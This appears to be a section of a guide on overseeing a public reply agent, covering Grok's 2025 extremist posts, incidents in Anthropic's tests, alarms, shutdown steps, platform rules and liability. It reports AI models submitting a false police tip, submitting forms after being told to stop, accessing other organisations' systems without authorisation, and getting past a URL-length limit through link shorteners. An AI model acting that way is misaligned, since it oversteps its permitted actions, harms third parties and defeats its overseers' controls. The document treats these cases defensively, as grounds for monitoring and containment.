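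## Watching a live agent and switching posting off again

Asking the agent the same test questions every night can reveal that its model has changed, but by then the changed model may have been answering passengers for most of a day. Once replies are live, the transport company needs a way to notice faults quickly, stop the agent and deal with the replies it has already posted. xAI had to do this with a bot that answered the public on X, and Anthropic had to do it with test agents that acted on other organisations' websites.

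### Grok's sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into Grok's public account on X. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts, according to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok began to draw on those posts even when they contained extremist views. Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes.

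The faulty code was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. That was 6 p.m. in New York, which fits reports that xAI froze the account that evening. People could still chat with Grok privately.

Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's first statement, from the same day, which said the company was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. xAI also thanked X's users for helping it identify problems, which suggests it relied at least partly on the public to find them.

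xAI's explanation then changed. On 9 July, Elon Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The later statement blamed the code update, and said xAI had removed the old instructions, restructured the system and begun publishing Grok's new system prompt (its standing instructions). If xAI had acted only on Musk's explanation, it might have trained Grok to resist provocation and left the old instructions in place.

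xAI had already published Grok's system prompt once, after an incident in May. Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a bad edit, but the July fault came from code elsewhere in the system. The transport company should therefore retest its agent after changes to the software that gathers context, even if the model and its written instructions stay the same.

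### A false tip that nobody noticed

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

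The model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. Based on the transcript, the record of what the model did, Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. The police hadn't known about it, but they then found it in their records, where their website had marked it as spam, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The website's filter, rather than any control of Anthropic's, kept the tip from reaching investigators.

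Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on this and similar cases. It describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it had previously done only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests.

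Two of the form cases are particularly relevant to a posting agent. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. In the other, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. So the transport agent must have no way to post to the real account if its test account fails during a dry run.

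Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. In July 2026, it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group. These included a fourth case from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

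### How exposure grows

The expected number of harmful posts before anyone notices a fault is:

posts per hour × hours to detection × failure rate

The transport agent publishes 500 replies a day, or about 21 an hour. Suppose an update makes 5% of them harmful. If the company took 16 hours to stop the agent, as xAI did, the agent would publish about 17 harmful replies (20.8 × 16 × 0.05). The table shows the results for other delays.

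| Delay | Where it comes from | Replies published | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | A possible target for the company | About 10 | 0.5 on average |
| 16 hours | Grok, from the update to the pause | 333 | 17 |
| 72 days | The Philadelphia tip, from submission to discovery | 36,000 | 1,800 |
| At least 182 days | Anthropic's January incident, from the event to discovery | At least 91,000 | At least 4,550 |

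The delay should include the time it takes to stop the agent after someone notices the fault. Anthropic reported that it began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all of them that day, although the earliest incident it had found by then dated from April.

Halving the posting rate, the failure rate or the detection time halves the exposure, but detection time varies the most. The January incident went unnoticed for more than 2,000 times as long as the nearly two-hour exposure at Meta. Few operators could cut their posting rate or failure rate by anywhere near that factor.

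Averages can also mislead, because the agent may be wrong most often when it is busiest. Suppose 200 passengers an hour ask about a disruption and the agent gets half the answers wrong. In two hours, it would publish 200 wrong answers, compared with about two at its usual rate of questions and a 5% failure rate.

Checking a random sample of published replies may be too slow to catch harmful ones. If staff read one in ten, the first harmful reply they catch will be, on average, the tenth one published. There is also about a 5% chance that they miss the first 28. If the agent posts roughly one harmful reply an hour, the first catch would take ten hours on average.

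### Caps, holding times and loops

A daily cap limits the total number of replies but not how fast they go out. With a cap of 77, the agent could publish all 77 in the first half hour of a disruption. Adding an hourly cap of ten would limit the two-hour example above to 20 replies, about ten of them wrong. The other 190 passengers each hour would have to wait for staff in the middle of the disruption, so an employee should publish a checked notice that answers most of them at once.

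The agent may look for ways around a cap. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5, got around this limit by using free link-shortening services. Similarly, a posting agent that has reached its reply cap might answer in a quote post or an original post. The publishing process should count all of these towards an overall cap and alert staff when the agent tries another route after a refusal.

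Holding each reply for ten minutes gives the company time to cancel it. Three or four replies would usually be waiting, and if an alarm went off within five minutes of a faulty draft, the company could stop it before publication. If detection takes 16 hours, the hold stops only three or four of 333 replies. The delay also makes the answer useless to someone who asks at 8.10 about the 8.15. The company could exempt answers that software has checked against current service data, and check the rest again when the hold ends.

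Reply limits within a thread keep the agent from being drawn into an argument. For instance, an employee could take over after the agent has replied twice to the same person, with a limit of five replies for the whole thread in case many people join in. The publishing process has to count the replies because a model's statement that it will stop is not reliable, as Shapira and colleagues found.

These limits also stop most loops between bots. An agent that answers another bot once a minute publishes 60 replies an hour, nearly three times its normal output. If the other bot starts a new thread each time, a per-thread limit won't help, so the company also needs a daily limit per account. Rapid, near-identical exchanges should alert staff even below these limits. Someone may deliberately start a loop to run up the operator's bill, an attack that Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, calls "Denial of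 Cash".

### Alarms that reduce the agent's powers

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop the company has built for its own tests. If a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Another Anthropic system, self-assessment, only flags problems for review. Claude rates the safety of a conversation just after it responds. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, the system finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags. For high-priority conversations the figure is 94%, and the false positive rate is 1%. Both systems may miss some of the same harm, and Anthropic acknowledges that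 people can deliberately evade self-assessment.

Suppose the transport company has a monitor that catches 78% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If a single flag made the company require approval for every reply, false flags would trigger that about five times a day. Three false flags would fall in the same clock hour only about once a month, so three flags in an hour is a more practical threshold for the alarm. If a fault made 20% of replies harmful, the alarm would usually go off within an hour or two. If it made 5% harmful, the alarm would take about 12 hours on average, and the agent would publish about 12 harmful replies in that time.

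The company therefore needs other alarms as well, including some that respond to a single event.

| Event | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Three flags from the monitor in an hour | Every reply needs approval |
| A complaint that a reply has accused someone | Every reply needs approval, and an employee reads the complaint immediately |
| An attempt to publish through a blocked route | All posting stops |
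| Missing or outdated service data | Replies about departures wait for staff |
| No answer from the employee on call to an hourly test alert | All replies wait until someone answers |

Software should be able to reduce the agent's powers without a person's permission, but only a person should restore them. People could abuse the complaint rule by inventing accusations to silence the agent. This would delay about 21 answers an hour until an employee dismissed the complaint, which is acceptable because the same rule catches real complaints early.

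The account's profile should name whoever runs the agent and give contact details for someone who can switch it off. The Philadelphia police could not complain about the tip because they didn't know it existed, and the model had left the name and contact fields blank. A driver without an X account might learn about an accusation from a colleague, so the company should also accept complaints by phone. The agent should not handle complaints about its own replies.

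After a complaint, staff can search the logs for other replies with the same fault. For each attempted reply, the logs should contain the passenger's message, the context the model received, the draft, the result of each check and whether the agent published it. Staff should search the whole log rather than just the days when they think something went wrong. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic could search more widely only because it had kept its transcripts. It scanned about 481 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no new cases as severe as the first four.

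### Withdrawing the agent step by step

Suppose a driver's colleague calls to say that the agent has publicly apologised for the driver being drunk at work. The company doesn't know whether this is true. It should take the following steps, starting before it knows the cause:

1. Stop the queue. An employee turns off replies at the publishing gate, cancels any that are waiting, including those in scheduling tools, and confirms that a harmless test reply fails.
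2. Revoke the agent's write credential, including any refresh token, and end its browser sessions. This protects the account if the gate itself is faulty. If the agent also publishes service notices with that credential, staff now have to post them by hand.
3. Preserve the evidence. Staff save the public thread, the logs, the agent's memory and the exact versions of its model, instructions and other software. They also turn off any automatic deletion of logs.
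4. Correct or delete the reply. An employee does this from a separate login, because the agent's credential no longer works.
5. Notify the people affected, starting with the driver. The company tells them what the agent published, how long it was public and what the company has done about it.
6. Write down the conditions for return and name the person who will decide whether the agent has met them.

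If someone has stolen the credential, revoking it comes first, because the thief can post without going through the agent's queue. Saving the thread should delay the deletion of an accusation by no more than a minute or two.

The right correction depends on the mistake. If the agent gave a wrong departure time, staff should reply with the right one before deleting the original, since passengers may be on their way to the station. If it wrongly accused someone, they should delete the reply and publish a correction that doesn't repeat the claim. A correction such as "We were wrong to say that our driver was drunk" would spread the allegation to people who had missed the original.

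The company shouldn't wait for a full investigation before it notifies people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials said on 9 October that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

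An operator may not need to switch off everything an agent can do. xAI froze Grok's public account but left private chat running, and its later explanation suggests that the fault was specific to the public bot, though xAI may not have known this when it froze the account. The transport company could keep posting automatic service notices if it is confident that the fault affects only replies, but a wrong timetable or a stolen credential could affect both.

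The company should practise the first two steps before it needs them. Dehghantanha proposes "Time-to-Contain" as a measure of an agent's security. The company can measure its own by having the agent publish a harmless mistake on a test account and timing how long staff take to stop the agent. At least one test should happen at night or on a weekend, when the person who knows how to revoke the credential may be unavailable.

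### What deletion cannot repair

People may already have acted on a deleted reply, even if no copy of it survives. If the reply accused a driver, the driver's neighbours may remember the accusation without seeing the correction, and other bots may have repeated the claim.

Official reactions can also outlast the posts. After Grok's posts in July 2025, Turkey blocked access to some of its content for insulting President Erdogan, according to Maginative's *elon musks xai apologizes for groks antisemitic rants that praised hitler*. Grok's comments about Polish politicians also became a matter for the European Commission.

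An agent can also send things that its operator cannot delete. The Philadelphia tip went into the police department's records, where police found it months later. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. Officials did not consider them. A limit of one application per site would have prevented 19 of them.

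### When posting may resume

Anthropic has said it will end its internet cutoff only after confirming that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch behaviour like the cases it reported. This is better than setting an end date, because the cutoff lasts as long as the problem does. However, Anthropic didn't define "reliably", so outsiders can't tell how close it is to meeting this condition. In tests, its new controls blocked every reported case, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how well the controls would handle new ones.

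Anthropic set more specific requirements for outside evaluators in August, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*. Evaluators must check that the test environment is secure before they start, tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, and monitor it in real time. xAI's statement, as Engadget quotes it, lists repairs to Grok but no test that Grok had to pass before replying again.

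The transport company should first reproduce the accusation using the old version of the agent and the saved thread. It can then give the corrected version the same complaint, along with 300 variations that name other drivers or describe other kinds of misconduct. If none produces an accusation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for similar complaints. A 1% failure rate is too high for unsupervised replies to accusations, which should need approval anyway, but the test result is reasonable evidence that the repair worked.

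The company should also replay the incident to see whether its alarms would now stop the agent within 30 minutes. If they would, the agent can return to the stage where staff approve every reply. If staff can't reproduce the accusation after many attempts, they can't tell whether a repair has fixed it, and a month without another incident would not justify letting the agent post on its own again.

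## What platforms and the law require before an agent may post

Even after the transport company decides that its agent has passed its tests, the agent needs X's permission to reply. X can refuse an agent with a perfect record, and it can change its rules between stages. The law adds duties that apply whatever X allows.

### X's conditions for a reply bot

The transport company needs X's written approval for AI-generated replies, but X's policy pages give different instructions for applying. The automation rules direct applicants to their contact at X or the developer portal, while the developer guidelines direct them to a policy support form. Neither page lists what an applicant must show or how long a review takes, so the company should apply during the dry run, when a delay would do little harm.

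Other conditions are easier to check. An automated account must carry an "Automated" label on its profile, say in its bio that it is a bot and who runs it, and link to an account that a person manages. These disclosures give anyone the agent wrongs a person to contact. Scott Shambaugh had nobody to contact when an anonymous operator's agent attacked him.

The agent must also stop contacting anyone who asks it to. X suggests detecting common phrases such as "stop", but for a transport company this could put a passenger who asks whether the 8.15 stops at the airport on the opt-out list. An employee or a second check should therefore confirm doubtful cases. The opt-out list should be part of the publishing process.

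X allows one automated reply per interaction but doesn't define an interaction. A passenger's follow-up question presumably starts a new one. The rule would stop an agent from answering one question with three posts, but two bots could still reply to each other in a loop, since each sends only one reply at a time.

If an outside vendor runs the agent, it must describe the automated actions it will take and get the company's express consent to them, in addition to the consent the company gives on X's login page. The vendor must ask again if it substantially changes what its software does. A vendor hired to publish service notices would probably need new consent before it enabled replies. This is the closest X's rules come to requiring a staged release, although the company can consent without seeing any test results.

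X bans automation through its website and may permanently suspend accounts that use it. In February 2026, Mint quoted Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warning that X would probably suspend any account without a human tapping on the screen, along with "all associated accounts", even if the owner was only experimenting. He exempted the official API, but advised developers to hold off on connecting their bots. X could therefore suspend a company's main account over a dry run that read mentions through a browser, even if the agent had not yet published anything.

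### The restriction of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, X built part of its consent rule into the API, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog. The API now accepts a reply only if the original poster has "summoned" the replying account by mentioning it or quoting one of its posts.

The restriction covers the Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans, which most developers use. It does not affect original posts, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). Cubbins, writing for PiunikaWeb, reports that X exempted Enterprise customers and Public Utility apps.

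The agent can still reply to a passenger who mentions the transport company. But elizaOS's sample code for replying to posts on the home timeline would now mostly fail on these plans. If an employee tags the agent under a stranger's complaint, the agent can reply to the employee but not directly to the stranger.

The block doesn't exactly match X's written rules. Someone who quotes a delay notice to mock it has summoned the agent, but the automation rules also require that the person has clearly asked to hear from it. Those rules count a reply to one of the company's posts as a sign that the person wants contact, but the block may not. X automatically adds the company's username to such a reply, and the changelog doesn't specify whether that counts as a mention. The company should test this before launch, because many passengers will reply with a second question.

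Replying too quickly to follow-up questions may also cause a problem. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* reports that X labels some replies as spam if they arrive within seconds and the original post did not tag the replying account. The username that X adds automatically to a reply does not count as a tag. For 30 days, X hides the labeled reply from recommendations and doesn't notify the person it answers. X exempts larger and trusted accounts, but if the agent uses a new account, a passenger might not notice its prompt answer to a follow-up.

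In April, X also removed quote posts, likes and follows from the self-serve plans. X's *Create or Edit Post* confirms that quoting through the API now requires an Enterprise plan, so most developers' agents can't use quote posts to get around a block on replies. Cost is unlikely to deter the company, since X charges $0.01 for a summoned reply, and 500 a day would cost $5.

X encourages developers who need to reply without being summoned, including those running large customer service operations, to consider Enterprise access. The transport company might well buy it. X's written rules would still bar the agent from approaching strangers, but the API would no longer block replies that weren't summoned, so the company would have to add that check to its own publishing process.

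X applies a much stricter limit to the official bot accounts it launched in August, which businesses can use to handle bookings and queries in private chat (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). According to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*, the bot's token can read posts and can read and send private messages. X rejects requests for any further permission, including permission to publish. The bot has no password or login, so an agent can't post through a browser session either. Revoking the token stops the bot but keeps the account. The transport company could use such a bot to collect booking references, which X's rules forbid it to request in public.

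### Reddit, Meta, Bluesky and Mastodon

Reddit regulates access earlier than X does. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires explicit approval before anyone reads its data through the API, so the transport company would need permission even for a read-only agent. Reddit's explanation of Rule 8 counts AI agents as "apps", which must register and identify themselves.

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a label for permitted automated accounts on 25 March 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). The [App] label was due to appear on profiles from 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). Reddit also planned to check whether humans ran some accounts, without requiring real names.

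In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the rules of eight platforms. They found that most of Reddit's rules on bots and AI content came from individual communities, so an agent allowed in one community may break the rules of another. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta said it would restrict or disable accounts created or used through scripts. Developers can use Meta's official interfaces instead, but software that publishes through other people's accounts generally has to pass Meta's App Review first.

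Bluesky has no comparable approval process for posting. Its developer guidance tells bots to like, repost or reply only when a user has tagged them. X's summons rule is similar, but an agent on Bluesky can break the rule there and keep posting until moderators act.

On Mastodon, each server's administrators set its rules. Radivojevic and colleagues cite a code of conduct that required bots to tick a box marking the account as automated, describe their purpose and name their owner. The server they used, mastodon.social, also made users agree to disclose generative AI. An agent's replies can also reach people on other servers, whose moderators can block the agent even if its own server allows it.

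### What enforcement has caught

Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested whether eight platforms would notice an unauthorised bot. They created the accounts by hand, then used browser automation to log in and publish AI-generated content. They checked the posts from 10 June to 31 July 2024 and published their paper that September.

The bot posted on every platform. Facebook and Instagram each suspended it three times before a fourth attempt worked, and TikTok slowed it down with repeated CAPTCHAs. Paul Brenner, the senior author, called Reddit, Mastodon and X "trivial", according to the University of Notre Dame. Interns with a high-school education and minimal training could launch the bots.

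The test was narrower than its result suggests. Each post contained only the word "test", or a simple image or video, so moderators had little reason to examine it closely. The bot never replied to anyone, for ethical and legal reasons. On Reddit, it posted in a private community the researchers had created, so it broke no rule. The study is good evidence that these platforms missed a single harmless post in 2024, but it predates X's reply restriction and Reddit's labels.

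X has since announced enforcement on a much larger scale. In July 2026, Bier wrote that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that were "automating replies using chatbots". Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reproduces his statement, and The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported the removals on 25 July. Bier said most of the accounts posted about AI to attract followers and paid promotions. He also said that one persistent spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months, and that X now needed 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method.

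The figure is X's own, and Bier's statements don't give the number of accounts X removed by mistake or missed. The figure does show that automated replies continued on a large scale five months after the API restriction. Operators that follow the rules must stay within the official API's limits, which spammers can avoid by bypassing the API.

Bier also wrote that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" runs counter to X's mission, though X's automation rules permit it with approval. An operator that plans to approve every reply at first and later let the agent reply autonomously should make sure its permission covers both stages, because X might allow the first and refuse the second.

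X sometimes flags legitimate accounts by mistake. One user told Bier that X had restored a wrongly flagged account about 12 hours after a request for review. In March, a bug in a new spam filter wrongly flagged some accounts for roughly 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The transport company would receive about 250 questions in 12 hours, so it needs another place to publish service notices.

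Since October, X has also asked accounts it suspects are bots to prove that a human manages them (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). The person submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID. An employee could do this for the transport company, but passing the check would not show whether anyone reads the agent's replies.

### Disclosure law in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties matter for an agent that posts on social media.

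First, developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious when someone tags Grok, but not when a transport company's account mixes employees' answers with the agent's. People must get this information clearly and no later than their first interaction. X's label appears on the account's profile, which a passenger reading a thread may never open, so adding "automated reply" to the text of each reply would be safer.

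Second, developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. EU negotiators reached a compromise in May 2026 that gives developers until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market before August. A company that rents a model should ask its supplier how the marking works and whether it remains detectable in a short post.

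Third, operators must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A notice that the airport line has closed might qualify. Disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text, or it has gone through editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The company might therefore rely on this exception while staff approve every notice, but lose it once the agent publishes them without approval. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

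California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure avoids liability. Using an undisclosed agent to give departure times would probably fall outside the law, but using one that posed as an employee and made false claims to sell a passenger an expensive ticket could break it. The law applies to public platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors and places no duty on the platforms.

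In 2025, Maine adopted a broader consumer rule that requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if a reasonable consumer could otherwise mistake it for a human. The consumer doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive. A company that serves several states will usually find it simpler to label every automated reply than to work out which law covers each customer.

### What consent and disclosure leave untested

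Together, these rules let people know that they are talking to software, find out who runs it, and avoid messages they did not ask for. They especially protect strangers whose complaints an agent might otherwise answer. But an agent can follow every rule and still send a passenger to the wrong platform. A label may make the passenger more cautious, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

In its automation rules, X tells developers to make sure their software performs well and continues to do so, but the rules set no error rate and require no test. X also recommends filtering for sensitive language and checking that a post still exists before replying to it, but neither measure would catch a factual error such as a false departure time. X may ask for more when it reviews an application, though it has not published any such criteria.

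The consent rules protect even less against manipulation, because an attacker can give consent by mentioning the agent. The theft from Grok's wallet happened ten weeks after X introduced the summons rule, and it began with the kind of exchange the rule allows.

### Who is liable for a false statement

Defamation law deals with accuracy, but only after publication. If a transport company's agent apologises for a named driver's drunkenness and the driver was sober, the driver could try to hold the company, the agent's developer or X responsible.

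The company is the most obvious defendant, because the statement appeared under its name. In US and English law, repeating someone else's accusation generally counts as publishing it, so it would not be enough for the company to point out that a passenger made the claim first. Under X's automation rules, users are also ultimately responsible for what connected software does with their accounts. Those rules don't bind the driver, but they would make it hard for the company to blame X.

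X itself has more protection. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided. EU law protects hosts that don't know about illegal content, provided they act quickly once they learn of it. Section 230 probably would not cover text written by a company's own agent, since the company would have helped create it, but courts have not settled how the law applies to generative AI.

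Few disputes over AI statements have reached a decision, and most did not involve a posting agent.

| Case | Disputed statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia | A website chatbot gave a passenger the wrong rules on bereavement fares | In 2024, a tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | ChatGPT told a journalist that a radio host stood accused of embezzlement | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
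| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | Meta's AI linked an activist to the Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Grok wrote on X that taxpayers funded a campaign group | The court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI in September 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Google's AI summary said the state had sued a solar company | No judgment on the merits by the end of 2025 |

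The Hamburg case is the closest to a public reply bot. The court treated Grok's statement as xAI's own because it appeared on an account that xAI ran. But this was a preliminary order, issued without a full trial. And because xAI both developed and operated Grok, the case offers little guidance on how to divide responsibility between a transport company and the separate firm that built its agent.

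Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger just over C$800. The case was a small claim about a fare, not about harm to anyone's reputation, and the decision does not bind other courts. Still, a transport company would struggle to argue that a promise from its official X account deserved less trust than one on its website.

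OpenAI won the Walters case for reasons that might not help the driver's employer. ChatGPT had made the accusation to one journalist, who quickly established that it was false and did not publish it. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and the court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. Passengers have much more reason to believe an apology from a driver's employer, and a small "Automated" label on the profile would do little to warn them that it might be wrong.

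The driver might also sue the developer, particularly if the developer knew that the agent tended to repeat accusations and still sold it for customer service. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, make it easier to claim against developers for injury, damaged property or lost data. They don't cover harm to reputation alone, so the driver would have to rely on national law.

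In the US, a private person such as the driver generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. In the Walters case, the court considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and found that Walters had not shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently. The transport company's test results could therefore be evidence of reasonable care. Its records could also count against it, for example if graders flagged the same false apology during the dry run and a manager enabled public replies anyway.
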